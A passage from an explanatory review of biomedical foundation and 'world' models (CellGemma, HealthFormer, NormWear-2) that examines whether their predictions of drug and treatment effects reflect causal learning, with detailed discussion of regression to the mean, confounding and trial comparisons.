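The researchers also used CellGemma to choose new experiments aimed at making thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognise and attack. They used the model to screen 15,000 compounds and the loss of every gene. Laboratory tests of candidates absent from its training and evaluation data then identified compounds that increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines. The model predicted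 the effects of these interventions before anyone had the results, but it could have done so by learning which compounds have similar effects without learning why.

A drug with a well-understood mechanism allows a more specific test. Anisomycin stalls ribosomes, the machines that build proteins as they move along a strand of RNA. When one stalls, the next can run into it, and these collisions set off stress responses. At very high doses nearly all the ribosomes stall, so few are left to run into the others and the collision signal falls. A model of this mechanism should therefore predict the strongest signal at an intermediate dose. Ouyang (2026), in *CellGemma isn't mechanistic*, found that CellGemma predicted almost none of the expected response at any dose, including very high ones. This informal test of one drug is much weaker evidence about the model's general accuracy than the 32 settings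 are, but a high average correlation across thousands of interventions would not reveal this kind of failure.

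## Whole-body health: from reconstructed measurements to drug trials

Biologists can switch off the same gene in thousands of cells and compare the results, but health records mostly describe treatments that doctors and patients chose. A model trained on such records can forecast what usually follows a treatment without learning what the treatment does. Randomised trials provide an independent check because they assign treatments by chance. Lutsker and colleagues used published trials to test HealthFormer, a model of the whole body that was trained only on observational data.

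### One sequence for each person

The training data come from the Human Phenotype Project, which collected health data from 15,319 people. HealthFormer covers 667 kinds of entry, including blood tests, body scans, sleep recordings, glucose readings, gut bacteria, diet, exercise and medication. The researchers arranged each person's entries into one chronological sequence, and the model learned to predict each entry from the earlier ones. It receives the next entry's type and time, so it predicts only the value.

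HealthFormer is therefore a next-step predictor rather than a masked autoencoder, but it also learned from corrupted input. During training, the researchers randomly deleted single entries, blocks of entries and whole types of measurement so that the model could handle incomplete records. An extra term in the training loss trained it to predict a person's later visits from the first one. The researchers held out 3,217 people for testing.

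### Measurements from the same visit

In the easiest test, the model predicted each measurement from earlier entries in the same visit. The average correlation between predicted and actual values was highest for blood-pressure measurements at the ankle and arm (0.82), followed by body scans (0.81) and sleep (0.79).

Lutsker and colleagues acknowledge that measurements taken together help the model here. Simple arithmetic connects some of them. For example, non-HDL cholesterol is total cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol, and all three are among the 667 entries. The ankle and arm group includes both the pressures and their ratio. A model can restore such values without learning how the body changes, much as a wearable model can restore heart rate from the time between beats.

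The researchers also gave the model one measurement and had it predict another from a different part of the body. It predicted average waist size from the rate of breathing disturbances during sleep, with a correlation of 0.91. The model had clearly learned the association, but we can't infer from this what would happen if someone treated the disturbances. Excess weight makes the disturbances more likely, so treating them could leave waist size unchanged.

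### Two years later

A harder test used only a person's first visit to predict measurements about two years later. It covered the 1,364 test participants who returned. Average correlations ranged from 0.25 for ultrasound measurements to 0.65 for body measurements such as weight and height.

People tend to resemble their earlier selves, so the model's contribution is how much it improves on simple predictions from earlier values. Repeating the first value gave correlations only 0.0235 lower on average than HealthFormer's. The researchers also fitted a separate linear regression for each measurement, using only its first value and the person's age, sex and body mass index. HealthFormer's average advantage over these regressions was 0.0010.

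The paper's main text reports a more favourable comparison, in which HealthFormer did significantly better than the regressions on 51 measurements and significantly worse on 6. But its average advantage was only 0.0010, so smaller losses on other measurements cancelled most of those gains. On this evidence, HealthFormer, with 139 million parameters and access to hundreds of measurements, forecasts a typical measurement about as well as a regression with four inputs. It may have learned more about the body's dynamics than the regressions did, but this test gives little sign of it.

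HealthFormer's internal variables were more useful for predicting disease. In the UK Biobank, a large British health study, a survival model using these variables beat one using age, sex and body mass index for 27 of 30 diseases and causes of death. But a survival model using all the suitable numerical variables in the records beat the HealthFormer-based model on 17 of the 30.

### Changes during a nutrition trial

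The next test scored predictions of changes instead of levels, so the model could not do well just by predicting that heavy people stay heavy. It used a trial in which 200 people followed personalised diets for six months while wearing glucose sensors. None of them was in the training data, although the same research group ran both studies with the same sensor and method of recording meals.

The correlation between predicted and observed change was 0.78 for diastolic blood pressure (the pressure between heartbeats), 0.63 for body mass index and 0.61 for fasting glucose. The highest correlation, 0.89 for triglycerides, comes from only 13 people and has a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.97.

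Two features of the test make these correlations hard to interpret. One is *regression to the mean*. Someone whose blood pressure happens to read high on the first day will probably have a lower reading next time, even if nothing about their health has changed. A model can predict that fall from the first reading alone.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose nobody's health changes, and two readings from the same person differ only because of random noise. Let ρ be the correlation between such readings. The best forecast of the change is then

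−(1 − ρ) × (first reading − average reading)

and its correlation with the observed change is √((1 − ρ)/2). If ρ is 0.7, this correlation is 0.39.

The model also received measurements made during the trial, including glucose readings, diet records and results from interim clinic visits. Someone's total weight loss by the sixth month is much easier to predict if you know they had lost four kilograms by the third. In the imaginary case where nobody changes, one extra reading halfway through raises the correlation from 0.39 to 0.54, because it helps separate the person's usual level from the noise in the first reading.

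| Information available | Imaginary case: no real change, ρ = 0.7 | HealthFormer, average of six measures |
|---|---|---|
| First visit only | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| First visit and data from during the trial | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The exact match in the first row depends on the choice of ρ, which differs between measures. Body mass index, for example, varies little from one weighing to the next. If its ρ were 0.95, regression to the mean would produce a correlation of only 0.16, too low to explain the observed 0.63. Weighings during the trial might explain it instead.

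Lutsker and colleagues compared HealthFormer only with a forecast of no change. HealthFormer had a lower average error on nine of ten measures, but a forecast that only allowed for regression to the mean would also beat that baseline. If ρ is 0.7 and the noise is Gaussian, allowing for regression to the mean reduces the average absolute error by 8%. A regression on the first reading and the latest one available would be a fairer baseline. Without that comparison, the trial shows that HealthFormer can track changes in individual people, but not that it has learned how diet causes them.

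### Simulating 41 trial results

The most ambitious test compared the model's predictions with published effects of drugs and exercise. For each comparison, the researchers followed the same steps:

1. Create 200 imaginary patients, using the averages and spreads that the trial reported for its participants.
2. Have the model predict the outcome for each patient without treatment.
3. Add entries for the treatment to each record and predict the outcome again.
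4. Calculate the average difference as a percentage of the untreated value, and compare it with the published effect.

HealthFormer had learned only from the health records, so it could not have memorised the trial results, whereas a language model might have. It predicted the right direction in all 41 comparisons. In 30 of them, its average prediction also fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. Those 30 were made up of 21 of the 27 comparisons for main outcomes and 9 of the 14 for secondary ones.

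The table shows percentage reductions for two of the successes and seven of the eleven misses. Systolic pressure is the peak pressure during a heartbeat, LDL is the cholesterol that statins are meant to lower, and HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

| Treatment and measure | Predicted | Published (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.1 | 18.6 (17.5–19.7) |
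| Amlodipine, systolic pressure | 7.9 | 7.5 (6.5–8.5) |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7 | 46 (43–49) |
| Atorvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 25.1 | 37 (35.5–38.5) |
| Semaglutide, HbA1c | 11.4 | 19.3 (16.9–21.6) |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | 8.3 | 14.9 (13.8–16.0) |
| Losartan, systolic pressure | 15.0 | 17.4 (16.7–17.9) |
| Ramipril, systolic pressure | 10.1 | 2.4 (1.5–3.3) |
| Empagliflozin, systolic pressure | 9.8 | 3.1 (2.0–4.5) |

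The model underestimated the largest effects. Lutsker and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data, which come from the general population, where few people experience changes as large as those in the trials. The statin entries also don't distinguish moderate from intensive treatment, and few participants took the newest weight-loss drugs. Only about 62,000 of the 64 million entries in the data are for medication.

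The other four misses, like the one for empagliflozin on blood pressure, were overestimates of a diabetes or weight-loss drug's effect on a secondary outcome. The researchers suggest that observational data make these drugs appear to cause improvements that happened at the same time for other reasons. They offer no specific explanation for ramipril. The reason may be that its trial, HOPE, recruited people at high risk of heart disease whether or not they had high blood pressure, while many people in the training data probably took the drug because their blood pressure was high.

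### How demanding the trial comparisons are

All 41 published effects are improvements, so a rule that every treatment improves every measure would also have predicted every direction correctly. Random guessing would have had about a one in two trillion chance of doing so, but it is a poor baseline for treatments that are known to work.

Harmful side effects would have been a better test of direction. The paper's methods list two, a rise in HbA1c with statins and a fall in HDL cholesterol with beta blockers, but its results include neither. In a separate simulation, statins left HbA1c unchanged, and the researchers counted this as a correct prediction of no effect.

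That simulation is one of several checks that do provide some evidence against a general rule of improvement. In the model's predictions, rosuvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol but did not affect haemoglobin or sleep. Allopurinol, a gout drug, lowered uric acid but did not affect haemoglobin, while iron supplements affected haemoglobin but not uric acid. HealthFormer had therefore learned which measurements go with which drug. This is impressive because people who take blood-pressure drugs often have higher blood pressure than people who don't, so a cruder model could easily have predicted that the drugs raise it.

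Matching the size of an effect is harder than matching its direction, but a simple rule can do well here too. The paper gives full intervals for five single drugs' effects on systolic pressure. HealthFormer's predictions fell within the intervals for two of the drugs, amlodipine and the diuretic chlorthalidone. Predicting an 8% drop for every drug would have matched the same two. The 8% figure was chosen with hindsight, but the comparison shows why the count of 30 needs a baseline, such as the average effect of other drugs on the same measure.

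HealthFormer's predictions for two statins raise a similar doubt. The paper reports that the model ranked five cholesterol treatments in nearly the right order of strength, with rosuvastatin first. But in the trial comparisons, it predicted almost the same effect for rosuvastatin and atorvastatin, whose published effects differ by nine percentage points.

The published effects and the model's effects also measure different things. The published effects are changes from the start of the trial, while the model's are differences between treated and untreated patients. A change from the start includes anything that would have happened without the drug, such as regression to the mean. ALLHAT, the trial behind the amlodipine figure, compared blood-pressure drugs with one another and had no placebo group. Its 7.5% is therefore not a difference from untreated patients, and the close match with HealthFormer's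 7.9% may be partly luck.

### What imaginary patients leave out

A table of averages and spreads does not show how characteristics vary together in real people. If the researchers drew weight and blood pressure separately, as their description suggests, their simulated patients would lack the usual link between the two. The patients' records would also have far fewer entries than those in the training data, which have about 4,000 for a typical person.

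Real participants miss doses, change treatment and drop out. Trials usually count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, so the published effect includes these lapses. Lutsker and colleagues say their method cannot reproduce this kind of estimate. They also note that their comparisons cover measurements such as cholesterol, not events such as heart attacks.

The model's uncertainty ranges don't reflect these problems. For rosuvastatin, the range was 23.1% to 26.3%, far below the published 46%. The range measures only how precisely the researchers calculated the average over their simulated patients, so it doesn't show how likely the model is to be right about real ones.

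The researchers call HealthFormer an "initial health world model" but write, "we do not present it as a counterfactual or causal engine". They describe its forecasts as associations specific enough to test against trials.

### When the choice of treatment carries information

Associations between treatments and outcomes can mislead because doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment may also affect how the patient fares. Statisticians call this *confounding*.

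Suppose a drug lowers everyone's systolic pressure by 10 points. Half of all patients have severe disease and would have a pressure of 170 without the drug. The other half have mild disease and would have 140. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The average pressure is then 154 among treated patients and 146 among untreated ones, so the drug appears to raise blood pressure by 8 points.

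A model that also receives the severity of the disease can compare patients who are equally sick and find the true reduction of 10. HealthFormer's many measurements help here because they probably capture much of what influences a doctor's choice. But they leave out some influences, such as a doctor's impression that a patient is getting worse.

Confounding can also exaggerate a benefit. If people who start a diabetes drug also eat better, and the data don't include their diet, the model's estimate of the drug's benefit will include the effect of eating better. Lutsker and colleagues suspect this kind of error for empagliflozin.

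Another of their simulations is especially open to this problem. To predict the effects of CPAP, a machine that keeps a sleeper's airway open, they reduced the recorded number of breathing interruptions by 75% and had the model predict other measurements over the following year. It predicted falls in blood pressure, blood sugar, triglycerides and a marker of liver damage.

But people with few breathing interruptions also differ in other ways from people with many, so editing the record may only make the patient look like someone healthier. The rest of the record, including body weight, stays the same, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The researchers present these predictions as candidates for future trials, not as evidence that the treatment works.

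### A masked model with treatment settings

HealthFormer learned to predict what comes next. *Toward World Modeling of Physiological Signals with Chaos-Theoretic Balancing and Latent Dynamics* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes NormWear-2, which instead learned by masked reconstruction, filling in randomly hidden patches of body signals and data from simulated chaotic systems. To make a forecast, the researchers add hidden patches to the end of a recording and have the model fill them in.

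Treatment settings enter as extra channels beside the body's signals. An insulin dose, for example, becomes a line that rises while the dose lasts and then returns to zero. The model forecasts

p(future signals | past signals, past and future treatment settings)

A second method adapts the forecast to the individual. It sorts the model's internal variables for that person into a few groups, counts how often the person moves from one group to another, and uses those frequencies to generate what comes next.

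Luo and colleagues tested NormWear-2 on data from 8,026 people. Their score combines six measures, covering the size of the errors, the signal's shape and frequencies, and its similarity to the true signal in a trained encoder's internal variables. In the table, "running average" means a forecast that repeats the average of earlier values. Lower values are better throughout.

| Data | Absolute error: running average | Absolute error: NormWear-2 | Combined score: running average | Combined score: NormWear-2 |
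|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.772 | 0.842 | 0.769 | 0.457 |
| Daily activity | 0.585 | 0.653 | 0.606 | 0.466 |
| Meals and glucose | 0.761 | 0.851 | 0.709 | 0.474 |
| Diabetes treatment | 0.875 | 1.008 | 0.801 | 0.578 |
| Kidney dialysis | 0.832 | 0.886 | 0.752 | 0.575 |

On all five datasets, NormWear-2 had a better combined score than the running average but a larger absolute error. A realistic signal can have a larger error than a flat line, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The results suggest that NormWear-2 produces signals of the right kind but is less good at predicting the value at a given moment.

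In a section of the paper with "counterfactual validation" in its title, Luo and colleagues examined kidney dialysis, in which a machine removes waste and excess fluid from the blood. Clinicians control how fast the machine removes fluid. The researchers forecast patients' systolic blood pressure and plotted the errors for different removal rates. The relative error was below 0.2 in most cases, and they concluded that the model had learned how blood pressure responds to the treatment.

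This doesn't test a counterfactual, because each forecast concerns a rate that a clinician actually chose, and nobody knows what the patient's blood pressure would have been at another rate. A model that ignored the rate might also have a small error if blood pressure usually stays close to its previous value.

Dialysis is also a clear case of confounding. Luo and colleagues explain that clinicians slow or stop fluid removal when a patient has symptoms such as chest discomfort. If those patients also tend to have falling blood pressure, slow removal will coincide with falling pressure in the records. A model could learn this pattern and forecast accurately, yet wrongly predict that slowing fluid removal would make a patient's pressure fall.

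### What a model of interventions has to show

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Biosignals*, set two requirements for using models like these to simulate interventions. The model's input must include an action that a person could have set differently, such as a drug dose. There must also be evidence that the model has learned the action's causal effect.

Four of the nine models that Bao and colleagues list fail the requirement for a genuine action. Two take no intervention as input, and two treat a change in diagnosis as the action, although nobody can choose which disease a patient has. HealthFormer and NormWear-2 both take genuine actions as inputs.

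The requirement for a causal effect is harder to meet. Researchers can sometimes estimate causal effects from ordinary records, but they have to assume they have measured everything that influences both treatment and outcome. They also need *overlap*, meaning that similar patients sometimes received different treatments. According to Bao and colleagues, HealthFormer's developers went beyond checking that its predictions change with the treatment by comparing those predictions with trial results. Bao and colleagues describe the evidence for NormWear-2's response to treatment as qualitative.

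They identify three features of the body that make causal effects hard to learn:

- **Delayed effects.** The time between an action and its result varies. Sheiner and colleagues, for example, found that the delay between the concentration of a paralysing drug in the blood and the paralysis itself differed from patient to patient. If a doctor gives several treatments before anything changes, a model may credit the wrong one.
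- **Other influences.** Posture and breathing alter heart signals, and a patient's condition can affect both the next treatment and the outcome. Earlier treatment may in turn have affected that condition, which makes the causes harder to separate.
- **The body's own ongoing changes.** Rabuffo and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 electrical pulses to the brains of 36 people with epilepsy. The brain's state just before a pulse helped to predict its response, even when the pulses were identical.

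Because the body keeps changing by itself, a model can forecast well while making little use of the treatment.

### Applying the checklist

Bao and colleagues turn these difficulties into a checklist, which includes whether a model predicts when an effect will appear. HealthFormer's simulations give some reason to doubt that it does. Its predicted LDL cholesterol fell progressively over twelve months of statin treatment, whereas STELLAR, the trial behind the published statin figures, lasted only six weeks. Each month of simulated treatment added more drug entries to the record, so the gradual fall may partly reflect the growing number of entries.

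To account for other influences, the checklist calls for comparison with controlled experiments where possible. HealthFormer's developers made such comparisons, though their imaginary patients had weaknesses. Luo and colleagues made none in their dialysis analysis.

Because the body is always changing, Bao and colleagues recommend comparing forecasts made with and without the treatment record. Both should use the same past measurements and time horizon. If the treatment record doesn't improve the forecast, the model's accuracy is no evidence that it has learned what the treatment does.

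Neither model has clearly passed this test. HealthFormer's predictions change when a drug is added to the record, but that doesn't show that they become more accurate. In the nutrition trial, accuracy improved as the researchers added diet records, glucose readings and clinic results together, so the separate contribution of diet is unknown. The dialysis analysis reports errors at different treatment settings but doesn't compare them with errors when the settings are hidden.

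Passing the test would not be enough by itself. In the blood-pressure example, knowing who received the drug improves the forecast because it reveals who has severe disease, even though the apparent effect has the wrong sign. A treatment with a large effect can also fail the test. If doctors treat every patient whose pressure is above 160 and no one else, the past measurements already determine who receives the drug, so the treatment record adds nothing to the forecast. The checklist therefore combines the comparison with evidence from controlled experiments.

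A randomised trial would avoid both problems, because it assigns treatment at random, regardless of the patient's condition or the doctor's judgement. Researchers could give a model the participants' pre-trial records and have it predict each person's outcome under both treatments. They could then check whether the predicted difference between the groups matches the real one, and whether the treatment works better for the people with the largest predicted benefits. Lutsker and colleagues call for calibrating HealthFormer against new randomised trials. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) likewise argues that such models need evidence for each purpose, and points to the longer history of simulation in diabetes.

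Even a successful trial would establish effects for groups of similar people, not for each individual. Each participant receives only one of the treatments at a time, so nobody observes what would have happened on the other. Lutsker and colleagues note that testing counterfactual predictions for one person would require that person's results on several comparable treatments, which are much harder to collect.
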